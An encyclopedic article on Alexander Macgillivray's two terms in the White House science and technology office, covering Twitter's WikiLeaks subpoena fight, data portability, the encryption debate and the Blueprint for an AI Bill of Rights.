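# Alexander Macgillivray in the White House: Privacy, Technology and AI Policy under Obama and Biden

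## Macgillivray's career and the office of the US Chief Technology Officer

Alexander Macgillivray is a technology lawyer who served twice in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science and technology and coordinates federal policy on them. He was a Deputy US Chief Technology Officer under Barack Obama from September 2014 to January 2017, and Principal Deputy US Chief Technology Officer under Joe Biden from December 2021 to June 2023. In practice, the second role put him in charge of the office, because Biden never appointed a US Chief Technology Officer (US CTO).

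In his first term he worked on privacy, encryption and data portability, which is the ability to move personal data from one service to another. His second term included the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House paper, as well as a plan for shared research computing, a meeting with the heads of AI companies and a study of a digital dollar. Much of this work was collective. White House papers tend to carry the name of an office or a president, and an official at Macgillivray's level signs a few of them, speaks for others and helps with more that list no author. His share of any one policy depends partly on what his posts allowed him to do.

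### Harvard, Google and Twitter

Macgillivray began studying internet law when it barely existed as a subject. Larry Lessig, the law professor and activist, recalled him as a student in the first "Law of Cyberspace" course that Lessig taught at Harvard Law School, according to The Washington Post's *White House names Google’s Megan Smith the next Chief Technology Officer* (2014). Macgillivray was also involved early on in Harvard's Berkman Center (now the Berkman Klein Center), which studies the internet and its rules. Data & Society's *Alexander “amac” Macgillivray* says he helped found the centre, while Just Security's *Alexander Macgillivray* describes him only as one of its early people. He then litigated at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, a Silicon Valley law firm, for clients such as the Internet Archive and Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences.

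Macgillivray worked at Google from 2003 to 2009, where he rose to deputy general counsel and handled much of the legal fight over the company's book-scanning project. He also created the job of "product counsel", a lawyer who sits inside a product team and advises while the engineers are still deciding what to build, when a legal or privacy problem is easy to fix. A White House technology office does something similar for policy by trying to involve people who understand the technology before officials make a decision. The Verge's *Escape from PRISM* (2013) traced his attitude to user data to Berkman and Google. It credited him with a large part in Google's transparency reports, which count government demands for user data, and with resisting the Justice Department when it wanted records of people's searches.

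Twitter hired Macgillivray as general counsel in 2009, and he stayed until August 2013. He also came to run public policy, communications, corporate development, and trust and safety, the staff who write and enforce a platform's rules on abuse.

One case from those years shows how he approached privacy and speech, and how limited a victory could be. On 14 December 2010 the Justice Department obtained a sealed court order for data on Twitter accounts tied to WikiLeaks, which had been publishing secret US government documents. The order was issued under section 2703(d) of the Stored Communications Act, the law on government access to customer records held by service providers. eWeek reported that it covered names, contact details, billing records, connection times and IP addresses, but not the content of messages. The order also barred Twitter from telling the users about the request.

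Twitter went to court over the gag and "challenged the secrecy, not the subpoena itself", wrote Cohen (2011) in *Twitter Shines a Spotlight on Secret F.B.I. Subpoenas*. The court unsealed the order on 5 January 2011 at Twitter's request, according to the later court opinion that emptywheel (2011) reproduced (the opinion misprints the year as 2010). The users could then learn of the order and fight it themselves, which Ammori (2011), in *Twitter's Response to WikiLeaks Subpoena*, saw as the purpose of Twitter's challenge. Three of them fought it, namely Birgitta Jonsdottir, a member of Iceland's parliament, and the programmers Rop Gonggrijp and Jacob Appelbaum.

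The users lost on 11 March 2011, when a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ruled that the government could collect the records, as the ACLU's *Twitter Wikileaks Court Order* recounts. The judge reasoned that the users had no standing to object because the government had not asked for content. According to the ACLU of Virginia, they appealed the ruling that kept some court papers secret, but not the order to hand over the records. Twitter had won its users only a hearing, though even that was unusual. Hayden (2011), in *Twitter Resists WikiLeaks Subpoena*, quoted Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, who pointed out that the law did not require the government to report how often it used such orders.

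Macgillivray's personal role in devising the challenge is less certain than his reputation suggests. Hayden relied on a Fast Company writer who found it "reasonable to assume" that he had led it or played a significant part. A New York Times profile from the following year, excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Twitter's Free Speech Defender*, simply says that he challenged the Justice Department. As general counsel, he was responsible for the decision either way. The same profile reports his view that defending free speech gave Twitter a competitive advantage, so his principles aligned with his employer's interests in this case, though they might not in government.

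### What the office can do

Congress created OSTP in 1976. The U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors* and the sections that follow it set out the Director's job, which is to advise the President on scientific and technological questions, judge the quality of the federal research effort, and help with research budgets and with coordinating the agencies' programmes. These functions do not include writing rules for companies, investigating them or fining them. Regulators and law enforcement agencies hold those powers, and OSTP has to persuade them to act.

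Its main tools are therefore meetings and documents. OSTP staff co-chair the committees of the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that in practice works through lower-ranking officials from across the government. The staff hear from companies, universities and civil society groups, and they settle disputes between agencies over which one should lead on an issue. They can also publish a general framework and hope that agencies follow it. Blevins (2023) gives the Blueprint as an example in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a guide written for Congress.

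How much a published framework matters can depend heavily on whether anyone backs it, particularly the President. OSTP has not always coordinated agencies well, even though that is its purpose. In July 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still pressing OSTP to make better use of the council's committees and to track agencies' progress on shared goals.

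OSTP's small budget also limits what it can do. Congress gave it $7.96 million for fiscal 2023, and the President requested 46 full-time posts in his budget, up from an estimated 33 the year before. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which also works directly for the President, expected to have 516. OSTP has some say in how other agencies spend. Each year it issues a memorandum on research priorities with OMB, advises agencies as they draft their budgets and comments again while OMB negotiates with them. But it does not see the finished proposals before they reach OMB, and the President, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices.

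OSTP's size has hardly changed since. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the request for fiscal 2027 at the same $7.965 million, with 33 posts. The National Science Foundation, which unlike OSTP funds research, had about $8.8 billion in fiscal 2026, more than a thousand times as much. If OSTP designs an expensive program, another agency has to run it and Congress has to fund it.

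The US CTO is a fairly loosely defined post within this small office. Obama proposed it during his campaign and filled it in 2009, but The Washington Post described its mission as "fuzzy at times". Todd Park, the second US CTO, spent part of his time helping to fix HealthCare.gov, the government's failing health insurance website. The post had no basis in statute until 6 January 2017, two weeks before Obama left office. A law enacted that day lets the President designate one of OSTP's Associate Directors, who need Senate confirmation, as US CTO. This mattered for Macgillivray's second term because appointing a CTO now required a Senate vote, while appointing a deputy did not.

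The dates for each CTO below come from the encyclopedia article *Chief Technology Officer of the United States*.

| US CTO | In post | Macgillivray's position |
|---|---|---|
| Aneesh Chopra | May 2009 – February 2012 | General counsel, Twitter (from 2009) |
| Todd Park | March 2012 – August 2014 | General counsel, Twitter (until August 2013) |
| Megan Smith | September 2014 – January 2017 | Deputy US CTO |
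| Michael Kratsios | August 2019 – January 2021 (acting from January 2017) | Outside government |
| Vacant | January 2021 – January 2026 | Principal Deputy US CTO (December 2021 – June 2023) |
| Ethan Klein | Since January 2026 | Outside government |

### Deputy to Megan Smith, 2014–2017

On 4 September 2014, the White House announced Macgillivray's first appointment and named Megan Smith as US CTO. Smith was an engineer and a vice president at Google[x], Google's experimental lab. Macgillivray was a lawyer who would work on policy. *Obama names former Google, Twitter officials to White House tech jobs* (Rampton, 2014) reported that he would advise on big data, privacy, intellectual property and other internet issues. He replaced Nicole Wong, another lawyer who had worked at Google and Twitter and who had just helped lead a White House review of big data and privacy.

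The White House's hiring from Google and Twitter drew criticism. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, objected to the continuing role of former Google employees in the administration, though his questions were about Smith. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, admired Macgillivray for Twitter's resistance to censorship but worried about people moving between the technology industry and government. The film industry's trade association politely welcomed Smith and Macgillivray, despite his past work as a lawyer for Creative Commons, and asked them to remember responsibility as well as innovation.

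Macgillivray ranked below Smith, who ran the CTO office and was an Assistant to the President, and he was not her only deputy. In May 2015, Macgillivray and Smith (2015) announced the arrival of Ed Felten in *The White House Names Dr. Ed Felten as Deputy U.S. Chief Technology*. Felten was a Princeton computer scientist who had been the first chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator. From then on, the office had at least two deputies who knew privacy well, one from law and one from computer science, which makes it harder to credit either with the office's work on the subject.

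Macgillivray left the White House in January 2017, at the end of Obama's presidency. Over the next few years he co-founded Alloy, a data and technology non-profit, and was its general counsel in its first year. He sat on the board of Data & Society, a research institute focused on the social effects of data and automation, and advised the Mozilla Foundation's technology policy fellows. He also co-founded the Trust & Safety Professional Association, for people who do the kind of work he had overseen at Twitter.

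### Running the office under Biden, 2021–2023

Macgillivray announced his return on Twitter on 21 December 2021. He wrote that his first priority was to grow the tech team, and OSTP was still looking for a CTO to lead it, as Johnson reported for the trade site MeriTalk. Macgillivray was formally joining as second-in-command, and OSTP's leadership said that he would help to find the CTO, according to FedScoop's *Former Obama administration tech policy leader joins White House OSTP*.

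Bloomberg Law's *Biden Artificial Intelligence Aide Departs White House Tech Team* (2023) says Macgillivray "effectively ran" the CTO office because Biden had not nominated a CTO. OSTP said a CTO would take over the team once the President had nominated one and the Senate had confirmed the nominee. Until then, Macgillivray led it as principal deputy, and Blevins lists a Deputy US CTO alongside him.

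The team he led was more involved in AI than his job title suggests. It included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, which coordinates federal work on AI, and the US Chief Data Scientist. According to Data & Society, his own portfolio included AI, privacy, cryptocurrencies, platform regulation, wireless spectrum and web accessibility. He had advised on some of these subjects in his first term, when someone else ran the office, but now he was the person the rest of the White House would consult about them.

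The significance of this is easy to overstate. Macgillivray was a Deputy Assistant to the President, a rank below the one Smith had held, and the vacancy was not unique to technology. In February 2023, every Associate Director post at OSTP was vacant, and officials the Senate had not confirmed ran all six policy teams. Blevins raised the concern that such arrangements could weaken Congress's oversight of the office. They also meant that Macgillivray's authority came entirely from his superiors, who changed repeatedly.

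Eric Lander, a geneticist, was Director when Macgillivray returned. About seven weeks later, on 7 February 2022, Politico reported that a White House investigation had found credible evidence that Lander bullied staff. The White House announced Lander's resignation the next day. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led OSTP's Science and Society team, took on the Director's duties until the Senate confirmed Arati Prabhakar on 22 September 2022. Nelson went back to the Science and Society team, and Prabhakar was Director for the rest of Macgillivray's time. He had three superiors in under eighteen months, and the Blueprint came out within weeks of the handover from Nelson to Prabhakar.

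Growing the team was difficult because OSTP had so few funded posts. An OSTP staff list from October 2022 names 136 people, several times the number of posts in its budget. The office makes up the difference largely with civil servants on loan from other agencies, academics on temporary assignment and fellows whose salaries often come from outside bodies, which gives it expertise it could not otherwise afford. Politico reported that money from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had indirectly paid two people while they worked at OSTP, and in January 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley demanded records on such arrangements. Smith and Macgillivray had faced similar criticism when they joined the office in 2014.

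### Departure and successors

Macgillivray's last day was 8 June 2023. According to MeriTalk, Dominique Duval-Diop, the Chief Data Scientist, and Denice Ross, a Deputy US CTO, continued to lead the team, and there was still no nominee for US CTO. By August, Deirdre Mulligan, a lawyer who had spent most of her career among computer scientists, held his old post and had three deputies, according to Axios (2023). In *Keynote With The White House's Deirdre Mulligan* (2024), Mulligan called him "my predecessor" and recalled that he had lamented at the same conference a year earlier how few people worked on both technology and law.

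Biden left office in January 2025 without having named a CTO. In March 2025, Donald Trump nominated Ethan Klein, a nuclear engineer who had advised on technology policy during Trump's first term. The Senate confirmed Klein as part of a group of nominees on 18 December 2025, by 53 votes to 43, ending a vacancy of nearly five years, according to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Ethan Klein to be fifth US CTO* (2025). Klein took up the post in January 2026 and reports to Michael Kratsios, who was CTO in Trump's first term and now directs OSTP. In May 2026, Klein was promoting AI agents for scientific research, according to Route Fifty's *US tech official calls for ‘transformational’ use of AI in scientific discovery* (2026).

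## Privacy, encryption and data portability in the Obama White House, 2014–2017

Macgillivray's own work in his first term is easiest to identify in data portability. On 30 September 2016, he and Jay Shambaugh, an economist on the President's Council of Economic Advisers, published *Exploring Data Portability* on the White House website. The post announced a request for information (RFI), a set of questions an agency asks the public before settling on a policy. Macgillivray also took part in the much more prominent debate about encryption, but his own views on it are harder to establish.

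### What counts as portable data

The Obama administration had been working on data portability since 2010, when it launched its My Data initiatives. These included Blue Button for health records, Green Button for electricity use, and similar tools for tax transcripts and student data. The law already required some portability for health records and certain government records, but many other services had no such duty. Macgillivray and Shambaugh wrote in 2016 that the idea was still alien to entire industries.

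Even the companies that offered portability disagreed about what it covered. Some included only the data users had entered themselves. Others also included what the service had recorded about them, such as how they used it, or even what it had inferred, such as the topics likely to interest them. The companies also disagreed about what made data portable. Some thought it was enough to show users their information on a screen, while others thought a new service had to be able to read it.

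These definitions determine what data a customer could take with them when switching from a Fitbit activity tracker to another brand after three years. If only the data they entered is theirs, they get back their height, their weight and any meals they logged. If the device's observations count too, they also get three years of steps and running routes, which is most of what they bought the tracker for. The widest definition would add Fitbit's inferences, such as its estimates of the calories they burned, though Fitbit would have a better case for keeping those because its own formulas produced them.

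The format determines what the customer can do with this data. A chart in the Fitbit app would meet the weakest definition of portability but would be little help to someone changing brands. In 2016, Fitbit users could already export their fitness data to a spreadsheet, as the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, noted in its reply to OSTP, *Request for Information Regarding Data Portability* (2016). Fitbit also suggested that they upload their GPS data to other apps. Users could therefore move their running routes to another service fairly easily, but the rest of their history might remain in a spreadsheet that no other tracker would accept.

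Macgillivray and Shambaugh thought the most important benefits of portability for users were perhaps backups and less danger of being locked in to one service. Someone who keeps all their photographs or tax returns with one company can be in trouble if it drops the product. Lock-in also weakens competition, because even a better new service struggles to attract customers who cannot easily leave their current one, and existing services have less reason to cut prices or improve. Portability could help the companies too, since people may trust a service more if they know they can leave it.

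Making data easier to move also creates risks. Some privacy and security advocates worried that people would share more than they should, and that a criminal who broke into an account could take everything in it. Macgillivray and Shambaugh also raised an economic objection, that a company that expects its customers to leave might invest less in them or be choosier about whom it takes on, so some people could end up worse off. They did not say how they weighed these risks against the benefits. They asked "whether and how" to increase portability, and proposed no rule.

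### The request for information and the replies

The formal notice, the Federal Register's *Data Portability* (2016), followed on 7 October. OSTP asked about five things:

1. the benefits and drawbacks of more portability;
2. the industries or types of data that it would help or harm most;
3. the steps that the government, companies and others might take to encourage or require it, with the pros and cons of each;
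4. best practices for putting it into effect;
5. anything else that OSTP should consider.

Macgillivray was the named contact, and postal replies were to be sent to him at his office, although OSTP's deputy chief of staff, Ted Wackler, signed the notice. The third question mattered most for policy because it covered whether to encourage portability or require it. But OSTP could not impose a requirement itself, and it had little time left to persuade anyone else to do so. Replies were due by 23 November, two weeks after the presidential election. Macgillivray and Shambaugh had already said they expected to report on the replies "to aid future policy makers".

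OSTP received 22 responses, MeriTalk reported. That is very few for a question that affects nearly everyone who uses the internet. Earlier that year, an OSTP request for comments on artificial intelligence had drawn 161, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted portability to mean that people could obtain their complete data and move it easily to other services. It told Macgillivray that OSTP's emphasis on backups understated the value of portability, which could give people real control over how companies used their data. But it acknowledged that a single case of identity fraud could expose a lifetime of personal information, so companies that offered exports would need strong security. It also acknowledged that much of the data belongs to more than one person. A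 friend who appears in a photograph may never have agreed to its being moved to another service, and the new service may not respect the old privacy settings.

These problems made the group cautious about legal mandates, which it warned could burden small and medium-sized companies the most. It suggested that the government run pilot projects, bring companies and experts together, and teach people how to move their data safely. It doubted that a single technical standard would suit every industry.

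The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), cared more about what others could build with the data. It argued in ITIF's *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016) that portability lets new services reuse data that an existing one has collected, and that it makes switching easier. It wanted the government to increase portability, particularly in some highly regulated sectors, but in many cases by encouraging it rather than requiring it. Although the Center began from innovation rather than individual rights, both groups saw a large role for voluntary action.

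OSTP published a summary of the replies in January 2017, when the administration had only days left to act on it. MeriTalk quoted Macgillivray as the summary's author. Many respondents thought new regulation unnecessary and preferred incentives. Others wanted new legislation, or more power for the health department to enforce existing law. Some pointed out that companies accepted portable data from competitors without making their own data portable. Health records got particular attention because some providers were blocking access to them. Macgillivray wrote that access to health data "can save lives", and the summary included a suggestion to review whether publicly funded institutions were benefiting from such blocking.

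Europe had already chosen to make data portability a legal right. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people receive the data they "provided" to a company in a machine-readable format, or have the company send it elsewhere. The United States appears not to have adopted a general federal right to portability by 2026, and its rules still differ by sector and state. Portability has gone furthest in health care, where a rule from Donald Trump's first term set a standard format for exchanging records. The White House said this would let patients get key medical information on their smartphones. In July 2025, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced voluntary pledges by companies to make health data easier to share. Its earlier request for comments drew nearly 1,400 replies in just over a month.

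California's Consumer Privacy Act also covers portability, but a legal right does not necessarily bring the competition that Macgillivray and Shambaugh hoped for. According to *The New Data Portability*, the Californian and European laws focus on ownership and oversight of data, with competition as a bonus. A large company can comply with them without giving a new competitor anything very useful.

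### Encryption and access for law enforcement

Encryption scrambles data so that only authorised people can read it. By 2015, Apple, Google and others were selling devices with encryption switched on by default, some of it so strong that the company itself could not unlock the data. Police could then be unable to read the data even with a valid court order. James Comey, the FBI director, warned that criminals and terrorists were "going dark", and wanted companies to ensure they could hand over readable data when a court ordered it.

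The main objection was that a way in for the police is also a weakness in the product, which many security experts thought hackers would sooner or later find. Others doubted that a US law would achieve much. New America's Open Technology Institute listed 16 popular encrypted apps that American law could not reach because they were foreign or open source. Tony Scott, the government's own chief information officer, told FCW that the "really bad people" would use encryption without a back door. This argument holds up well for determined terrorists, but less well for the many criminals who use whatever encryption comes with their phones.

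The administration decided in October 2015 not to seek legislation requiring access to encrypted data. It did not rule out such a law permanently, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Access Now, another digital rights group, petitioned Obama to oppose back doors publicly. The petition passed 100,000 signatures by late October, enough to require a White House response. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November and San Bernardino, California, in December, some members of Congress called for legislation, although it was unclear whether the attackers had used encryption to coordinate.

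White House officials met several of the groups behind the petition, including the ACLU and Human Rights Watch, on 10 December, according to FCW's *Privacy groups discuss encryption with White House*. Attendees said Macgillivray, Felten and Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, represented the government, according to a Washington Post story carried by NDTV. The White House would not comment on who attended. The officials mostly listened, but they said they were not seeking legislation "right now", wanted to move beyond the debate and thought policymakers needed to understand the technology better. They promised a fuller reply to the petition but made no other commitment.

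EFF missed the meeting after a mix-up over the invitation and spoke to White House representatives by phone instead. It argued that American companies could hardly refuse other governments the access they gave their own, and it worried that officials might privately pressure companies even without a law. It asked for a statement from Obama himself that ruled out back doors, opposed any law requiring them and told agencies to stop pressing for them. The representatives listened but revealed little about their position. They seemed to understand the technical objections without necessarily agreeing, which worried EFF.

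The December meeting is poor evidence of Macgillivray's own view, whatever his years at Twitter might suggest about it. The administration had made its decision two months earlier, in October, and an unnamed official said that the attacks had not changed the reasons for it. The people who described the meeting reported what the officials said as a group. None of these accounts shows who had argued for the decision inside the White House.

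The administration's position on encryption remained awkward in 2016. The Justice Department went to court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, then dropped the case in March after finding another way in. Obama said that month that doing nothing "can't be the right answer", but he also warned Congress against rushed legislation. In April, the White House was declining to support or oppose a bill from Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein to help judges order companies to assist with encrypted data. The Reuters story *White House Not Backing Encryption Legislation, Say Sources* (Fortune, 2016) attributed this partly to disagreement among federal agencies and partly to doubts that any such bill could pass in an election year. Privacy groups had avoided a back-door law for the time being, but the administration had not promised to oppose one.

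### Declassification and the last privacy report

Macgillivray also worked on access to the government's own information. On 25 June 2015, he spoke to the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President on when to release secret records. The board had announced that he would discuss how technology and skilled staff could help agencies manage and declassify their records. Agencies were creating digital records far faster than people could review them, and the board feared that the system would eventually collapse.

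A year later, at another Public Interest Declassification Board (2016) meeting, acting chair Bill Leary said Macgillivray's talk had been about Obama's desire for more technology and expertise to support open government. By then, the CIA was adopting review software it had tested with the University of Texas, and the CTO office had joined a group working out how other agencies could do something similar. But John Fitzpatrick of the National Security Council said that few agencies, if any, had spent money on this, and that the next budget cycle would fall under the next administration. The group did not yet have a finished plan, and Macgillivray's part in its work is unclear.

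The White House report *Privacy in our Digital Lives* (2017) set out the administration's broader record. Obama signed its opening letter, dated 17 January. Macgillivray may well have contributed, since his policy areas overlapped heavily with its contents, but the report credits no staff authors.

Much of the report lists achievements, such as new limits on bulk surveillance, a council to improve privacy practices across federal agencies and an agreement with the EU on transferring personal data. It also acknowledges that the US still lacked a general consumer privacy law. Obama had proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012, whose principles included individual control and focused collection of data, and his administration published a draft bill in 2015, but Congress did not pass it. The report takes no side on encryption. It acknowledges that technology can stop police from reaching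 data they have legal authority to see, and recommends weighing public safety, cybersecurity, free speech, privacy and other interests. Data portability is not among its seven areas for further attention, even though OSTP published Macgillivray's summary the same month.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, was unimpressed by the White House's privacy report. EPIC's *White House Publishes Privacy Report, Data Breaches Continue to Rise* (2017) pointed to the rise in data breaches and identity theft under Obama and to the lack of a US data protection agency. The White House removed the report from its website on the day Trump took office, according to IAPP's *Obama White House releases report on privacy and innovation*.

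### Felten and the 2016 AI report

Macgillivray and Felten both attended the encryption meeting, but Felten was the deputy who led the office's main work on AI. He and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote the National Science and Technology Council's October 2016 report on AI. Terah Lyons, an adviser to Megan Smith, was the subcommittee's executive secretary. Smith and John Holdren, the Director of OSTP, signed the covering letter. The front of the report does not list Macgillivray, and it thanks other contributing staff only as a group.

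The subcommittee considered how to regulate products such as self-driving cars, how AI might affect jobs, and how to keep it safe. It also raised concerns about fairness and accountability when AI makes important decisions about people, and noted that even experts can struggle to explain or predict what an advanced system does. OSTP returned to those concerns in the Blueprint six years later, when Macgillivray was running the CTO office.

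## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) grew out of an opinion piece, WIRED's *Americans Need a Bill of Rights* (2021). Eric Lander, then the Director of OSTP, and his deputy Alondra Nelson published it in October 2021, two months before Macgillivray joined. One of their examples was hiring software that learns what a company's existing staff are like and then rejects well-qualified applicants who differ from them, such as women programmers. EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022) quotes OSTP's aim of clarifying "the rights and freedoms we expect data-driven technologies to respect".

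OSTP spent the following year gathering opinions. It held six panel discussions with think tanks and advocacy groups, and met civil rights organisations and companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its formal request for information covered only biometrics, which are technologies that identify or analyse people from their faces, voices and bodies. It drew 130 responses, and more than 300 people attended two listening sessions on the request.

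Much of the work on the Blueprint took place inside the government. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022, described the process to Hendrix (2022) in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The team tried out its ideas on agencies as it wrote, and making sure that everyone in the government was comfortable with the text took time. OSTP published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022.

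### Who wrote it

The Blueprint does not list its authors, and accounts of its development differ. In a March 2023 speech published by the White House, Macgillivray said that the CTO office and Nelson's Science and Society Division "led the development" together. The Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI* credits Nelson with leading the Blueprint's drafting, public and interagency review, and adoption. Bloomberg Law reported only that Macgillivray "helped write" it.

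These accounts are compatible, but two of them come from interested parties. Macgillivray was speaking for his own office, and the Center for American Progress employed Nelson when it praised her. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, also wrote that Nelson "led the creation" of the Blueprint. Mulligan, who succeeded Macgillivray, had more reason than most to credit the CTO office instead.

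Nelson also opened the consultation panels for OSTP, along with Venkatasubramanian, Rashida Richardson and Sorelle Friedler, while Macgillivray does not appear among the speakers. Venkatasubramanian helped write the document, and Friedler, another computer scientist, was leading OSTP's work on it by December 2022, when Brookings held the public discussion *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Nelson was therefore the leader, and Macgillivray was a contributor who ran a partner office for about the last nine months. None of these accounts attributes a particular passage or decision to him.

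### Which systems it covers

Under OSTP's two-part test, the Blueprint applies to (1) automated systems that (2) could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services.

The first part is extremely broad. An automated system is any software or process that uses computation, even for part of the job, to determine an outcome, help someone make a decision, inform policy, collect data or otherwise interact with people. It does not have to involve machine learning. OSTP excluded only "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage, which does not influence decisions.

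The second part narrows the scope the most. It covers civil rights and privacy, equal opportunities in areas such as education, housing and jobs, and access to things like health care, credit and government benefits. A spreadsheet that ranks job applicants would qualify, but a more sophisticated program that recommends chess openings probably would not.

OSTP deliberately avoided defining AI. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that organisations call the same technique AI when they want to sell it and something else when they would rather not discuss it. He gave the example of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of an outcome. He thought the EU had made a mistake by trying to define AI in its own law, and that a government should ask who is being hurt. The drawback is that people can disagree about what counts as a meaningful effect, and the Blueprint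 sets no threshold.

### A hiring algorithm under the five principles

Nelson (2022), in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology*, called the five protections "simple, straightforward, common sense". The document is 73 pages long because a technical companion explains how to put each into practice. It describes a hiring tool that learned from a mostly male workforce and marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Suppose an employer wants to buy a similar tool to score CVs and pass the best ones to a recruiter.

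**Safe and effective systems.** Before introducing the tool, the employer should consult the people it will affect, including job applicants. It should then test the tool in realistic conditions and compare it with the recruiters who do the work now. If the tool does worse, the employer should be willing to abandon it. Under the Blueprint, a past correlation does not by itself make information relevant, so the vendor could not justify using a hobby merely because earlier successful applicants shared it. After launch, the employer should keep checking the results and let independent evaluators examine the system.

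**Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Removing applicants' sex from the data would not have fixed the tool, because the word "women's" was a proxy for sex. Developers should test which details correlate with sex, race, disability and other protected characteristics, and remove these proxies where they can. They should also compare outcomes between groups, try several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact. If a disparity remains, the employer should document it and justify any continued use of the tool.

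**Data privacy.** The vendor should collect only the data it needs for hiring, and should not sell that data or quietly reuse it elsewhere. Applicants should be able to see and correct their records. OSTP mentioned a former employee who lost a job offer, allegedly because a company had supplied false data about her job title. Consent offers little protection because someone who needs a job can hardly refuse, and OSTP accepted consent as a justification only where people can meaningfully give it. This principle is in some tension with the previous one because testing for discrimination requires sensitive information about applicants. OSTP proposed keeping that information separate from the data the tool uses.

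**Notice and explanation.** Applicants often cannot tell whether a person rejected them or software put them at the bottom of a list. The employer should tell them about the tool in advance, say who built and uses it, and explain a rejection when it happens or soon after. The explanation has to reflect the factors that actually led to the decision. Employment is one of the Blueprint's "sensitive domains", where OSTP wanted developers to use "fully-transparent models" that the people checking them can understand directly.

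**Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** An applicant should be able to opt out where appropriate and have a person consider the application, without a long delay or a penalty for asking. A rejected applicant should also be able to appeal. The reviewer needs the authority to overturn the result and training against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The employer should then correct the system so it does not repeat the error.

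Together these practices would have given the makers of the real tool several chances to catch its fault before it rejected anyone. They would also take a lot of money and time. OSTP asked for measures proportionate to the possible harm, but did not say how much of this a small employer would have to do.

### The principles after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight weeks after the Blueprint came out. On 9 May 2023, Macgillivray argued at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the Blueprint's rights "hold really well today", MeriTalk reported. He said the "gold standard" was to write laws and regulations that last as technology changes.

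His claim is right for decisions about people. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank CVs can discriminate just as it could with a purpose-built tool, and the same five protections apply. Venkatasubramanian had defended the broad scope to Hendrix on these grounds in October 2022, saying that what people meant by AI could change by November. The companion also directly addresses some harms of generative AI. OSTP listed apps that make fake nude images of real people among its examples of unsafe technology. It wanted developers to train models on personal data only when this was legal and matched people's expectations, and to remove the data of anyone who later withdrew consent.

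The Blueprint's practices fit general-purpose models less well, because they assume that a developer knows what a system is for and can test it for that job. OSTP warned against assuming that a test in one setting applies to another, but a language model may be used in thousands of settings its developer never considered. An employer using one to screen CVs could test that use, though it would usually know little about the training data. The call for fully transparent models is even harder to meet, because nobody can tell from a large language model's parameters why it preferred one CV. Taken literally, this call would keep such models out of hiring, medicine and criminal justice. That may be a defensible policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the document needed no changes.

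The Blueprint offers much less on dangers that do not involve a decision about a particular person. Developers are supposed to consider deliberate misuse and threats to a community's safety, which could include someone using a model to help make a biological weapon. But the companion suggests no tests for that, or for a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its remedy of withdrawing a dangerous system also fails once people can run their own downloaded copies of the model. The Biden administration later examined downloadable models separately, which Mulligan and Bamberger describe as an exception to its usual focus on particular uses of AI.

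ATARC's *Unpacking OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024) identified another gap, a "missing pillar" on control over intellectual property and public identity. The data privacy principle would only partly help an artist whose pictures train an image generator, or an actor whose voice an AI system copies.

### What "non-binding" meant

OSTP stated on the second page that the Blueprint is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It creates no legal rights or obligations, so a rejected job applicant could not sue an employer for ignoring it, and a regulator could not fine the employer. Following the Blueprint also would not guarantee compliance with existing law.

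The applicant would have to rely on existing discrimination laws, which apply whether or not an employer uses software. These laws also have gaps. Alex Engler, a Brookings researcher, told Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) could act against an employer that used HireVue's hiring software, but not against HireVue. Venkatasubramanian said the Labor Department had some further leverage because it could set hiring guidelines for federal contractors. OSTP acknowledged that some of the Blueprint's protections would need new laws.

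Since OSTP could not regulate anyone, it announced a list of other agencies' actions on the same day as the Blueprint. Harlan Yu, who runs the civil rights and technology group Upturn, thought the press had paid too little attention to this list. It included promises of guidance on tenant-screening software and recommendations on AI in classrooms. But some of the actions were not new. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) includes guidance on hiring algorithms and disability that the EEOC and the Justice Department had released in May, five months earlier.

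### Criticism and replies

On the day of publication, Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) called the White House "late to this party". The lack of enforcement drew more criticism than the timing. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* doubted that companies would regulate themselves when they generally profit from keeping their systems opaque. Engler supported the Blueprint overall and liked that it relied on agencies that knew their own sectors, but thought calling an advisory document a bill of rights was probably a mistake. Venkatasubramanian admitted that the team had discussed the title more than once.

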